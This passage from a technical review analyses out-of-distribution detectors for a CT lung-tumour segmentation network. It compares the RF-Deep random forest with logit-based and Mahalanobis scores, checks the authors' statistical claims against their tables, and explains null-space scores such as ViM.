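| Pulmonary embolism | RSNA PE | 1,225 | Near-OOD |
| Chest scans, COVID-negative | MIDRC | 120 | Near-OOD |
| Kidney cancer | KiTS | 489 | Far-OOD |
| Healthy pancreas | PancreasCT | 82 | Far-OOD |

The network learned to outline tumours on scans from Siemens machines, taken after an injection of contrast dye. The 140 lung cancer scans in the test came from several makes of scanner, some with contrast and some without. A detector that treats every unfamiliar scanner as an anomaly would therefore raise false alarms, which the test rightly counts as errors.

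The chest outliers show non-cancerous conditions such as embolism and inflammation, and the abdominal scans usually cover a larger stretch of the body.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan repeated the experiment 100 times, each time randomly dividing the patients into training and test groups, with no patient in both. For embolism and kidney cancer, they averaged the results over several balanced samples from the larger collections.

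RF-Deep ran in its dataset-specific mode, so its training examples, both familiar and unfamiliar, came from the same collections as its test cases. The logit-based scores depend only on the network, which had trained on a different lung cancer collection.

### The main results

The AUROC results are below, in percent, with 95% intervals over the 100 runs in brackets.

| Detector | Embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
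|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSoftmax | 88.6 (84.6–92.4) | 86.6 (81.8–90.1) | 95.7 (93.4–98.1) | 94.6 (92.6–97.5) |
| MaxLogit | 88.8 (85.1–92.4) | 89.3 (85.1–93.1) | 95.9 (93.6–98.4) | 93.5 (90.2–96.6) |
| Energy | 88.6 (84.9–92.2) | 89.3 (85.0–93.0) | 95.8 (93.4–98.4) | 93.5 (90.1–96.5) |
| RF-Deep | 95.8 (92.6–98.5) | 93.3 (89.9–96.0) | 100.0 (99.9–100.0) | 100.0 (100.0–100.0) |

The FPR95 results show larger gaps. Lower is better here.

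| Detector | Embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSoftmax | 38.4 (31.8–49.2) | 49.3 (39.5–59.8) | 23.3 (11.5–34.2) | 34.3 (24.8–49.3) |
| MaxLogit | 40.0 (24.8–52.5) | 41.6 (29.8–54.0) | 18.1 (10.4–27.4) | 30.9 (16.2–56.9) |
| Energy | 39.9 (24.8–52.6) | 43.0 (29.8–55.4) | 17.5 (10.4–26.7) | 30.0 (15.8–56.9) |
| RF-Deep | 15.2 (7.1–23.5) | 25.5 (16.8–36.2) | 0.1 (0.0–1.0) | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) |

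If a hospital set each detector's threshold to catch 95% of embolism scans, MaxLogit would wrongly flag 40 of every 100 lung cancer scans and RF-Deep would wrongly flag 15, on the more likely reading of FPR95 in this paper. With RF-Deep, staff would have 25 fewer false alarms to check per hundred scans. For the COVID-negative scans, the reduction would be about 16 per hundred.

If the same numbers are instead rates of missed outliers, MaxLogit would miss 40 of every 100 embolism scans and RF-Deep would miss 15. The difference between the two readings matters because a false alarm takes a few minutes to review, while a missed outlier can put a false tumour outline into a patient's record.

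The gain looks smaller in AUROC than in the share of wrongly ordered pairs because all the AUROC scores are already close to 100%. MaxLogit ranked an embolism scan and a lung cancer scan in the wrong order in 11.2% of pairs, and RF-Deep did so in 4.2%, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. On COVID-negative scans, the share of wrong pairs fell from 10.7% to 6.7%, a reduction of a little over a third.

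The largest gap in FPR95 is on the healthy pancreas scans, where energy had an FPR95 of 30% and RF-Deep had 0%. Abdominal scans look nothing like chest scans, but the logit-based scores use only the predicted tumour, and in some abdominal scans the network is about as confident in that prediction as it is in a real tumour. A threshold that catches 95% of the pancreas scans therefore also flags many lung cancer scans.

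RF-Deep's interval of 0.0 to 0.0 on these scans understates the uncertainty, because an interval computed by resampling shrinks to a single point when there are no errors to resample. Zero errors among 140 patients would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

MaxLogit and energy are nearly the same detector here, as expected from the algebra of two-class networks. Their AUROCs differ by less than 0.2 points on every group. MaxSoftmax's AUROC is 2.7 points below MaxLogit's on COVID-negative scans and 1.1 points above it on pancreas scans.

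### Does the stated lead match the table?

In the abstract of the journal version, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan give the forest's lead as 4 to 7 percentage points. This is accurate for the logit-based scores, where the difference in AUROC ranges from 3.99 to 7.21 points across the four groups of outliers and three scores.

That figure overstates RF-Deep's lead over the full set of alternatives, because RF-Radiomics, the forest that uses hand-designed image measurements, reached 91.3% on COVID-negative scans, only 2.0 points behind RF-Deep. In the text of their 2025 preprint, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan name MaxLogit as the next-best method on both kinds of chest scan and give RF-Deep's leads over it as about 7.7 and 4.0 points. Their table instead shows a lead of 7.0 points on embolism scans and lists RF-Radiomics as the next-best method on COVID-negative scans.

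The preprint also states that the confidence intervals do not overlap, and that this confirms a statistically significant advantage over all baselines. RF-Deep's intervals do not overlap those of the logit-based scores on embolism scans or either abdominal group. On COVID-negative scans, however, its AUROC interval of 89.9 to 96.0 overlaps those of all three logit-based scores and RF-Radiomics.

Two detectors' intervals can overlap even when one detector is better in every run. Suppose MaxLogit scores 86% in one run and 92% in another, because the second run has easier scans, and RF-Deep scores 90% and 96% in the same two runs. Their ranges overlap, yet RF-Deep is 4 points better each time. A fair comparison therefore uses the difference within each run. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used matched random seeds for all methods, so they could have calculated an interval for this difference, but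 the table gives only a separate interval for each method. The 4-point lead on COVID-negative scans is probably real, but the published intervals can't establish it.

The intervals are also a poor guide to how the detectors would do at another hospital. All 100 runs reshuffle the same patients from the same collections, so the intervals reflect chance differences between splits but not differences between hospitals' scans. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also chose four blocks per scan after comparing different numbers of blocks on these same four groups of outliers, which may favour RF-Deep slightly.

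### The smaller study of August 2025

The results of RF-Deep and the logit-based scores were closer in the first test. In the conference version, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used 140 lung cancer scans, 120 scans each for embolism, COVID-19 and kidney cancer, and 82 scans of healthy abdomens. They label one group "COVID-19" but cite the COVID-negative collection for it. The encoder was pretrained with SimMIM, a method that uses only reconstruction. The forests' results again come from 100 random splits of the patients, while those of the logit-based scores, which need no training, cover the full groups.

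This study included a fourth score, entropy. If the network gives voxel $v$ a tumour probability of $p$, the entropy is

$$H(v) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p).$$

Entropy is highest when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. For a single voxel in a two-class network, entropy and MaxSoftmax always rank two predictions the same way by certainty. They can rank whole scans differently because they weight uncertainty differently in the average. Suppose every voxel in one predicted tumour has a probability of 0.90, while in another 80% of the voxels have 0.99 and the rest have 0.54. The mean probability is 0.90 in both, so MaxSoftmax gives them the same score. The mean entropy is 0.33 in the first and 0.18 in the second. Entropy therefore scores mild doubt throughout a tumour as more anomalous than strong doubt in one part of it.

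The table gives AUROC first and FPR95 second, both in percent.

| Outliers | MaxSoftmax | MaxLogit | Energy | Entropy | RF-Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | 88.74 / 37.01 | 90.88 / 34.42 | 90.97 / 35.06 | 90.59 / 33.81 | 95.16 / 18.26 |
| COVID-negative | 89.53 / 53.25 | 91.30 / 37.01 | 91.05 / 37.01 | 92.47 / 53.24 | 92.88 / 27.66 |
| Kidney cancer | 96.72 / 12.34 | 97.51 / 7.14 | 97.50 / 7.14 | 96.97 / 12.23 | 99.81 / 0.11 |
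| Healthy abdomen | 97.26 / 14.29 | 98.12 / 6.49 | 98.12 / 6.49 | 97.55 / 12.95 | 99.89 / 0.72 |

On COVID-negative scans, entropy, which uses no labelled outliers, came within 0.41 points of RF-Deep's AUROC. The study reports no confidence intervals, but a gap that small on 120 outliers is effectively a tie.

The two detectors were still far apart in FPR95, at 53.24% for entropy and 27.66% for the forest. The likely explanation is that the network was about as certain on a minority of the COVID-negative scans as it is on real tumours. These scans hardly affect AUROC, which averages over all pairs of lung cancer and COVID-negative scans. But a detector that must catch 95% of the outliers has to catch most of this minority, and at the threshold this required, entropy also flagged more than half of the lung cancer scans. A hospital that could accept missing more of the outliers would see less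 difference between the two detectors.

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan did not include entropy, the logit-based score that had come closest to RF-Deep on chest scans, among the baselines in the later paper's main table. RF-Deep's 4-point lead on COVID-negative scans in this larger test might have been smaller with entropy included.

In the August study, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan report a total of 603 scans, but the groups they list add up to 582. MaxLogit's four error rates also match 53, 57, 11 and 10 scans out of 154, so the lung cancer group may have contained 154 scans instead of 140. Discrepancies of this size would not change the ranking on embolism scans, but they are another reason not to treat a difference of 0.41 points as meaningful.

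### Results with other encoders

A post-hoc detector has to work with whatever network a hospital already has, so a test on one network is weak evidence. The main results use the SMIT encoder, and Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan repeated the comparison with five other pretrained encoders, each fine-tuned to outline lung tumours. SMIT Lite uses the same pretraining as SMIT but has two layers in its third stage instead of twelve. SimMIM is pretrained by reconstruction alone, and iBOT by matching the features of a teacher copy. Swin UNETR combines reconstruction with recognising how a scan has been rotated and matching two altered views of the same scan. The last encoder is a publicly available version of Swin UNETR pretrained on different data.

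The table gives AUROC in percent and RF-Deep's lead over MaxLogit in points.

| Encoder | Embolism: MaxLogit | Embolism: RF-Deep | Lead | COVID-negative: MaxLogit | COVID-negative: RF-Deep | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIT | 88.77 | 95.80 | 7.03 | 89.31 | 93.30 | 3.99 |
| SimMIM | 89.39 | 93.70 | 4.31 | 87.55 | 93.20 | 5.65 |
| iBOT | 87.31 | 93.60 | 6.29 | 85.24 | 92.70 | 7.46 |
| SMIT Lite | 78.52 | 94.10 | 15.58 | 79.03 | 90.40 | 11.37 |
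| Swin UNETR | 83.88 | 89.60 | 5.72 | 83.85 | 88.90 | 5.05 |
| Swin UNETR, public version | 77.87 | 90.40 | 12.53 | 80.41 | 88.60 | 8.19 |

RF-Deep beat the best logit-based score with all six encoders on all four groups of outliers, in both AUROC and FPR95. These 24 comparisons reuse the same patients, so they are not independent, but they make it unlikely that the main result is specific to one encoder.

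RF-Deep's lead depends heavily on the encoder. On embolism scans, MaxLogit ranged from 78% to 89% across encoders, and RF-Deep from 90% to 96%. RF-Deep with its weakest encoder was about as accurate as MaxLogit with its best, so the choice of encoder can matter as much as the choice of detector. Over all four groups of outliers, RF-Deep's lead over the best logit-based score ranged from 3.5 points, with SimMIM on pancreas scans, to 18.8 points, with SMIT Lite on kidney scans. The abstract's "4 to 7 points" applies only to the SMIT network.

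SMIT Lite, which has a smaller encoder than SMIT, outlined lung tumours about as accurately. On embolism scans, RF-Deep lost less than 2 points with the smaller encoder, while MaxLogit lost 10. A hospital choosing between the two networks by segmentation accuracy would not have known that SMIT Lite's logits were much less useful for detecting outliers. Conversely, iBOT had the lowest segmentation accuracy of the six networks, yet MaxLogit did almost as well with it on embolism scans as with SMIT.

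AUROC overstates the forest's benefit with the public version of Swin UNETR. RF-Deep's AUROC on embolism scans was 12.5 points above MaxLogit's, but its FPR95 was 41.5%, compared with 43.7% for MaxLogit and 42.5% for energy. At a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, the forest would have misclassified only one or two fewer scans per hundred in the other group.

On COVID-negative scans, RF-Radiomics had an AUROC 0.3 or 0.4 points higher than RF-Deep with SMIT Lite and both versions of Swin UNETR, although Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan write that RF-Deep was the most accurate method with every encoder.

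The SimMIM results also allow a rough check on the August study, which used the same pretraining method. RF-Deep's AUROC on COVID-negative scans hardly changed between the two papers, at 92.88% and 93.20%. MaxLogit's fell from 91.30% to 87.55%, even though the scans came from the same collection of 120. On abdominal scans of healthy patients, MaxLogit's FPR95 rose from 6.49% to 14.82%. The cause is unclear. The networks may have come from separate rounds of fine-tuning, and the two papers give different patch sizes for the encoder. The drop of nearly 4 points in MaxLogit's AUROC between two experiments by the same researchers is about as large as RF-Deep's lead over MaxLogit on COVID-negative scans in the main table.

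### Labelled outliers on one side only

Only the forest had labelled examples, so the main table shows how much a hospital would gain by collecting a few dozen labelled scans instead of relying on the network's outputs. For embolism scans and the SMIT network, the gain is about 25 fewer false alarms per hundred lung cancer scans.

RF-Deep differs from the logit-based scores in both its input and its amount of supervision, so the table doesn't show that deep features contain more evidence than logits. Supervision seems to matter a great deal, because MD-Deep, which uses the same features without OOD examples, was no more accurate than MaxLogit on chest scans. A fair comparison would also train a small classifier on the logits, using the same labelled scans. RF-Deep's advantage also depends on knowing which outliers to collect for training, since its lead shrinks on kinds it wasn't trained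 on.

No other group appears to have published a replication as of December 2026. The same two researchers ran the August study on largely the same public collections, so it is not an independent check. Outsiders could repeat most of the work, because Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan have released their code and network weights, and the scans in the main table are all publicly available. They do not distribute their lists of scans, so a replicator would have to rebuild them. The code's documentation also links to a different source for the pancreas scans from the one the paper cites, and a replicator would have to determine which one supplied the 82 healthy patients.

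## Does the gain come from the features, the labelled outliers or the forest?

On chest scans, most of RF-Deep's lead over the logit-based scores comes from its labelled outliers. The deep features did slightly worse than the logits without these labels, but even a simple linear classifier trained on the same features did clearly better once it had them, and the random forest added another one to three points. On abdominal scans, the features alone are nearly sufficient.

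### Adding one ingredient at a time

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested several detectors that share some of RF-Deep's components. MD-Deep, the Mahalanobis detector, uses the deep features but no labelled outliers. A linear probe and a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) use both, but not the forest. The linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features, using learned weights, and a higher sum means that the scan is more likely to be OOD. The neural network does the same after passing the features through a layer of nonlinear units. RF-Radiomics uses the forest and the labelled outliers but not the deep features.

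The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Detector | Input | Labelled outliers | Embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | Logits | No | 88.8 | 89.3 | 95.9 | 93.5 |
| MD-Deep | Deep features | No | 87.3 | 84.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Linear probe | Deep features | Yes | 92.8 | 92.4 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| Neural network | Deep features | Yes | 93.0 | 92.9 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
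| RF-Deep | Deep features | Yes | 95.8 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RF-Radiomics | Hand-designed | Yes | 88.7 | 91.3 | 96.2 | 96.1 |

On embolism scans, replacing the logits with deep features loses 1.5 points, training a linear probe on labelled outliers gains 5.5, and replacing the probe with a forest gains 3.0. These changes add up to RF-Deep's 7.0-point lead over MaxLogit. On COVID-negative scans, the same changes lose 4.8 points, gain 7.9 and gain 0.9, respectively.

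For the abdominal scans, deep features raise AUROC to 99.2% without labelled outliers, so the labels and the forest together can add at most 0.8 points. A scan of the wrong body part differs from lung cancer scans in so many features that a generic distance is enough to detect it.

The forest's own contribution is the least certain. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan give no confidence intervals for the linear probe or the neural network, and both classifiers' AUROCs fall inside RF-Deep's interval on both groups of chest scans. FPR95 gives the forest somewhat stronger support on embolism scans, where the probe's 28.0% was outside RF-Deep's interval of 7.1% to 23.5%, although the neural network's 19.3% was inside it. The choice of classifier made little difference on COVID-negative scans, where FPR95 was 29.5% for the probe, 27.9% for the neural network and 25.5% for the forest.

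Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan attribute the gain to the forest's ability to learn complex, nonlinear boundaries. But a neural network can learn those too, and it beat the linear probe's AUROC on chest scans by at most about half a point. Tuning the probe and the neural network might reduce the forest's lead, because both ran with scikit-learn's defaults, which suit forests better. Multiplying a feature by 1,000 doesn't change how a tree splits the data, but it changes how a neural network learns and how much a linear probe's penalty on large weights restricts that feature. The probe also has far more features than training examples, so many sets of weights can separate its training blocks perfectly, and the default penalty determines which set it learns.

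### Was MD-Deep a fair test of features without labels?

The gains of 5.5 and 7.9 points from labels would be smaller if a better label-free detector replaced MD-Deep. MD-Deep's Mahalanobis distance over 1,488 features needs a covariance matrix with about 1.1 million distinct entries, estimated from far fewer lung cancer scans than there are features. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan used the Ledoit-Wolf method, which stabilises the estimate by pulling it towards a matrix in which all features vary equally and independently. The distance can then be computed, but the covariance estimate is still rough.

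A simpler distance can do better. In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) scored each image by the average distance between its features and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. They trained a Swin Transformer, the same type of network as the lung encoder, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. MaxSoftmax reached an AUROC of 94.7%, the Mahalanobis distance 91.3% and the nearest-neighbour distance 95.7%. With a ResNet-50, an older type of image network, the figures were 78.6%, 69.9% and 80.4%. The choice of distance therefore determined whether the features did better or worse than MaxSoftmax.

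Nearest-neighbour detectors also lack labelled outliers, and Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left them out because their results had shown detectors without such outliers to be ineffective on chest scans. But those results came from only one type of distance. They did try to improve MD-Deep with three published techniques, but all three lowered the AUROC. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, ASH removes most of the small ones, and X-Mahalanobis mixes features from different layers.

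| Detector | Embolism | COVID-negative | Kidney cancer | Healthy pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Deep | 87.3 | 84.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| MD-Deep with ReAct | 83.3 | 80.5 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| MD-Deep with ASH | 73.3 | 76.7 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 85.4 | 81.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

These failures are weak evidence about other label-free detectors. ReAct and ASH normally adjust features just before a network turns them into logits, but here they adjusted averages used to compute a distance. X-Mahalanobis could add little because MD-Deep already combines features from several layers.

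Results with other encoders also show that the contribution of unlabelled features varies. Each cell below gives the difference in AUROC points, first for embolism scans and then for COVID-negative scans.

| Encoder | MD-Deep minus MaxLogit | RF-Deep minus MD-Deep | RF-Deep minus RF-Radiomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIT | −1.5 / −4.8 | 8.5 / 8.8 | 7.1 / 2.0 |
| SimMIM | −0.8 / −0.7 | 5.1 / 6.4 | 6.5 / 3.4 |
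| iBOT | 0.5 / 0.9 | 5.8 / 6.6 | 4.3 / 2.2 |
| SMIT Lite | 7.4 / −0.5 | 8.2 / 11.9 | 5.2 / −0.3 |
| Swin UNETR | −6.0 / −9.7 | 11.7 / 14.8 | 1.9 / −0.3 |
| Swin UNETR, public version | −3.8 / −9.9 | 16.4 / 18.1 | 3.9 / −0.4 |

Even without labels, the features outperformed the logits on both kinds of chest scan with iBOT, and by a wide margin on embolism scans with SMIT Lite. Adding labels and a forest improved detection by 5 to 18 points with every encoder. The gain was largest with the two versions of Swin UNETR, where the Mahalanobis distance was least accurate.

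### Why labels help

A detector trained on labelled outliers estimates something different from a distance. Suppose that ID inputs have probability density $p(x \mid i)$ at a point $x$, outliers have density $p(x \mid o)$, and the two kinds are equally common. The probability that an input at $x$ is in-distribution is then

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)}{p(x \mid i) + p(x \mid o)} .$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) showed that this is the best possible score when the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, as they do in RF-Deep's dataset-specific mode. It also showed that ranking inputs by $p(x \mid i)$ alone is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates ID data from uniform noise, because uniform noise has the same density everywhere.

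MD-Deep models the lung cancer features as a single Gaussian and ranks scans by Mahalanobis distance, which is equivalent to ranking them by the Gaussian's density. In effect, it separates lung cancer scans from noise, while RF-Deep separates them from embolism scans.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose the density of lung cancer scans is 0.02 at scan A and 0.01 at scan B, while the density of embolism scans is 0.10 at A and 0.001 at B. Based on lung cancer density alone, B is more anomalous. But based on both densities, A has an 83% chance of being an embolism scan (0.10 out of 0.12) and B only a 9% chance.

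This result describes an ideal classifier with unlimited training data, so it does not guarantee that forty scans are enough. But it explains why labels help most on chest scans. Embolism scans share most of their anatomy with lung cancer scans, so many of them lie close to the centre of the lung cancer data.

Irrelevant features make the problem worse for a distance-based score. Suppose there are 1,488 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and embolism scans differ from lung cancer scans in only one of them, where their average is 3 higher. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared deviations in all the features. For lung cancer scans, it averages 1,488 with a standard deviation of about 55. The average for embolism scans is only 9 higher, which is small compared with that variation.

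| Features included in the distance | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The informative feature alone | 96.7% |
| The informative feature and 31 others | about 76% |
| All 1,488 | about 55% |

A classifier can learn from the labels which feature to use and that high values of it suggest an outlier. A classifier that used both facts would reach 98.3%, whereas a distance doesn't distinguish high values from low ones.

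Li and colleagues measured the effect of irrelevant features in real networks. They tested four image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on three sets of outliers. For each test they found the directions in which the ID and OOD features together varied most, and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. Discarding the rest improved AUROC by over 10 points on average. Choosing these directions required the outliers, so a label-free detector could not have done it. Directions that suited one set of outliers could also make detection of another set worse.

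They also estimated how well any detector could do with the same features by training a linear "oracle" on labelled ID and OOD features and testing it on unseen examples. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, dropping the irrelevant directions closed nearly the whole gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of near outliers, the oracle itself fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC, even with the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

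Li and colleagues overstate their case when they call this remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features, because a nonlinear classifier can separate some groups that a linear one cannot. The linear probe on the lung scans is an oracle of this kind, and the forest's AUROC on embolism scans was 3 points higher than the probe's.

Both the probe and the forest can concentrate on relevant features, the probe by giving them larger weights and the forest by splitting on them. The forest therefore rarely splits on an irrelevant feature when an informative one is available, whereas an irrelevant feature always contributes to a Mahalanobis distance.

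### How many labelled outliers are enough?

Training a small classifier on pretrained features with a few outliers is an older idea than RF-Deep. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) called it few-shot outlier exposure in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, then trained a linear classifier on its features, using a few labelled CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The test outliers came from the same ten classes as the training outliers, a setup similar to RF-Deep's dataset-specific mode.

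| Detector | Outlier images used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MaxSoftmax | 0 | 92.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 96.2% |
| Linear classifier | 10 | 98.7% |
| Linear classifier | 100 | 99.5% |
| Linear classifier | 1,000 | 99.7% |

Using ten labelled outlier images removed about two-thirds of the ranking errors that the Mahalanobis distance had made. When Fort and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, ten images gave an AUROC of only 88.7%, so a few labels help much more when the features already group the familiar data well. In a harder test with short bacterial DNA sequences, the outliers were 60 classes of bacteria discovered after the familiar ones. Ten labelled examples of each raised AUROC from 77% to 86%.

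Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that good features help. They trained one network only to tell CIFAR-10 images from general photographs, and another to do this while also learning to classify the CIFAR-10 images. Learning both tasks together lowered the average FPR95 on new kinds of outliers from 23.5% to 19.6%. RF-Deep also benefits from features learned on another task, although training its forest cannot change them.

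For the lung scans, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan increased the training set from five scans of each kind. Accuracy improved until there were 20 of each kind, then levelled off, and the improvement was larger for chest scans than for abdominal ones. Results also varied less from run to run as the training set grew.

They report that with 20 scans of each kind, AUROC averaged above 90% and FPR95 below 30% over the four groups of outliers. AUROC on chest scans could still be lower than 90%. If both abdominal groups had an AUROC of 100%, the two chest groups would only need to average more than 80% for the overall average to exceed 90%. The levelling-off is better evidence that 20 scans of each kind are enough, because it implies that a larger training set would have helped little. This evidence applies only to the kinds of outlier in the training set.

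### Do labels help with other inputs?

A random forest trained with labelled outliers does not always beat logit-based scores. RF-Radiomics is trained on the same scans as RF-Deep, but its inputs are selected from 293 hand-designed measurements instead of deep features. On embolism scans, its AUROC was about the same as MaxLogit's and 7.1 points below RF-Deep's.

The two forests' features cover different parts of the scan as well as being of different kinds, but Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan attribute any difference between the forests to the kind of feature. The hand-designed measurements cover only the predicted tumour, while the deep features mostly describe the tissue around it. Computing the hand-designed measurements over the whole block would show how much of the 7.1 points comes from covering a larger area.

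The location of the blocks matters less. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan kept the encoder and the forest but took the blocks from elsewhere in the scan, either one from the centre of the body or four from random positions. AUROC on chest scans remained at 92% or above. On embolism scans, placing the blocks around predicted tumours raised AUROC from 93.7% to 95.8% and lowered FPR95 from 20.0% to 15.2%. Block size also had some effect, with both smaller and larger blocks doing worse than the standard 12.8 cm on chest scans.

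The forest can therefore recognise most embolism scans without relying specifically on the false tumour. It may be using signs of disease elsewhere in the chest, but it may also be using effects of how these scans are acquired. Radiographers time the contrast dye to fill the arteries of the lung, which changes the appearance of much of the chest whether or not there is a clot.

Another experiment restricted the logit-based scores to the regions RF-Deep uses, averaging them only over tumour voxels inside the four blocks. MaxLogit's AUROC fell from 88.8% to 87.4% on embolism scans and from 93.5% to 91.6% on pancreas scans, and hardly changed on the other two groups. Its FPR95 on embolism scans improved from 40.0% to 36.7%, but remained far above RF-Deep's 15.2%.

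Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan conclude that RF-Deep's advantage comes from its features rather than from the regions it examines. The experiment supports the claim about regions, but it cannot separate the effect of the features from that of the labels, because the restricted logit-based scores still use no labelled outliers. The restriction also changes those scores very little, since they already used only predicted tumours and the blocks surround those same tumours.

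### The missing control: labelled outliers with logits

The experiments leave one combination untested, shown here with the AUROCs for embolism scans.

| Input | Without labelled outliers | With labelled outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 88.8% (MaxLogit) | Not tested |
| Deep features | 87.3% (MD-Deep) | 92.8% to 95.8% |

One could fill the gap by training a forest on the same scans as RF-Deep, but using a few dozen numbers that summarise the logits in each block. These could include the average, spread and percentiles of the tumour and background logits, and the number and size of the predicted tumours. If this forest reached 94% on embolism scans, the labels would explain most of RF-Deep's lead, and a hospital could get nearly the same benefit without access to the network's inner layers. If it stayed near 89%, the deep features would contain evidence that these summaries lack.

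Kuan and Mueller added each image's predicted probabilities to its features before computing the nearest-neighbour distance. This changed AUROC by at most 0.11 points over twelve combinations of network and dataset. They explain that a classifier computes its predictions from the features, so the predictions add little new information. The result does not show how well the predictions would work alone with labelled outliers. The explanation also fits the lung network less well, because its logits depend on features at every position in the scan, while RF-Deep receives only the average of each feature over a block. The logits could therefore contain details lost in the averaging.

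Labelled outliers can greatly improve a logit-based score when they are used to fine-tune the network. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, trained a network to classify photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases, then tested it on photographs of flowers as near-OOD data. The energy score had an AUROC of 40.4%, worse than guessing. Fine-tuning the network on 1,600 labelled outliers from a general image collection raised this to 95.2%. Adding a sixth output class for outliers gave 99.9%.

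The labelled outliers account for only part of the rise. Shah also trained a version without outliers that replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. Its AUROC on flowers was 79.4%, compared with 41.5% for the ordinary softmax. The six-class network also used separate outputs, so about two-thirds of the improvement from 41.5% to 99.9% came without any labelled outliers. Fine-tuning also changed the network's features, so the 95.2% for energy does not isolate the effect of labels on logits. A test for the lung network would have to keep its weights frozen, as RF-Deep does, and train only the small classifier on top.

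## Why can intermediate features keep evidence that the logits lose?

Although the experiment on logits is missing, the mathematics of a network's last layer gives a reason to expect features to contain more evidence than logits. The layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, and some changes to the features leave all of those sums the same. Such a change can affect a score computed from the features but not one computed from the logits.

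### The null space of the last layer

Write $z$ for the list of $d$ features that enter the last layer and $W$ for the layer's weights, with one row for each of the $K$ classes. Leaving out the constant that most networks add to each logit, the logits are

$$\ell = Wz .$$

Suppose a change $v$ in the features satisfies $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(z+v) = Wz + Wv = Wz ,$$

so the logits stay the same however large $v$ is. The set of all such changes is the null space of $W$. MaxSoftmax, MaxLogit and energy depend only on the logits, so each of them gives $z$ and $z+v$ the same score.

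Take an invented tumour network with three features and two classes:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first row gives the tumour logit and the second gives the background logit. Adding 1 to each of the first two features and subtracting 1 from the third changes neither logit, so the null space consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −1). Subtracting twice this vector from scan A's features gives scan B's features.

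| | Scan A | Scan B |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (4, 1, 1) | (2, −1, 3) |
| Tumour logit | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Background logit | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 3 = 2 |
| Softmax probability of tumour | 0.953 | 0.953 |

The null space consists of combined feature changes whose effects on the logits cancel out, even though every feature here affects at least one logit. Suppose that in nearly all lung cancer scans the second and third features are about equal. Scan A fits this pattern, but in scan B they differ by 4, so a detector with access to the features could flag scan B.

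The null space has at least $d - K$ dimensions, so its size depends on the network. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions have no effect on the logits. A ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has 768 features for the same 1,000 classes. Its null space normally contains only zero, so one could recover the exact features from the logits. MaxLogit and energy still lose information, because each reduces the 1,000 logits to one number.

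The lung network, by contrast, has two logits per voxel, so only two independent directions of change in the last layer's features can affect its output at each voxel.

### Scoring what the last layer drops

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how to alter an image heavily while changing its features only within the null space. The classifier stays confident even though the altered image resembles nothing in its training set. NuSA, an early score, detects such images by computing how much of the feature vector's length lies outside the null space. With photographs of textures as the outliers for an ImageNet classifier, NuSA reached an AUROC of 95.50%, higher than the logit-based scores.

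The amount in the null space is a crude signal, though. In the example above, the ratio is 0.84 for scan A and 0.95 for scan B, so NuSA would rank A as more anomalous. A better detector has to learn what familiar features look like.

The Residual score does this by finding a limited number of directions that account for most of the size of the training features. (These are the leading eigenvectors of $X^{\top}X$, where each row of $X$ holds the features of one training input.) It then measures how much of a new input's features lies outside those directions:

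$$r(z) = \lVert z - Pz \rVert ,$$

where $P$ projects onto them. In the example, they span the plane in which the second and third features are equal. Scan A lies in that plane and scores 0, while scan B scores $4/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$.

Residual takes no account of the classes. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why it did worse on photographs of plants and animals, where detection depends on subtle differences between similar classes. Their own score, ViM (virtual-logit matching), therefore combines the residual with the logits. It turns the residual into the logit of an extra "OOD" class and uses the probability of that class as the score:

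$$S_{\text{ViM}} = \frac{e^{\alpha r(z)}}{e^{\alpha r(z)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\ell_k}} .$$

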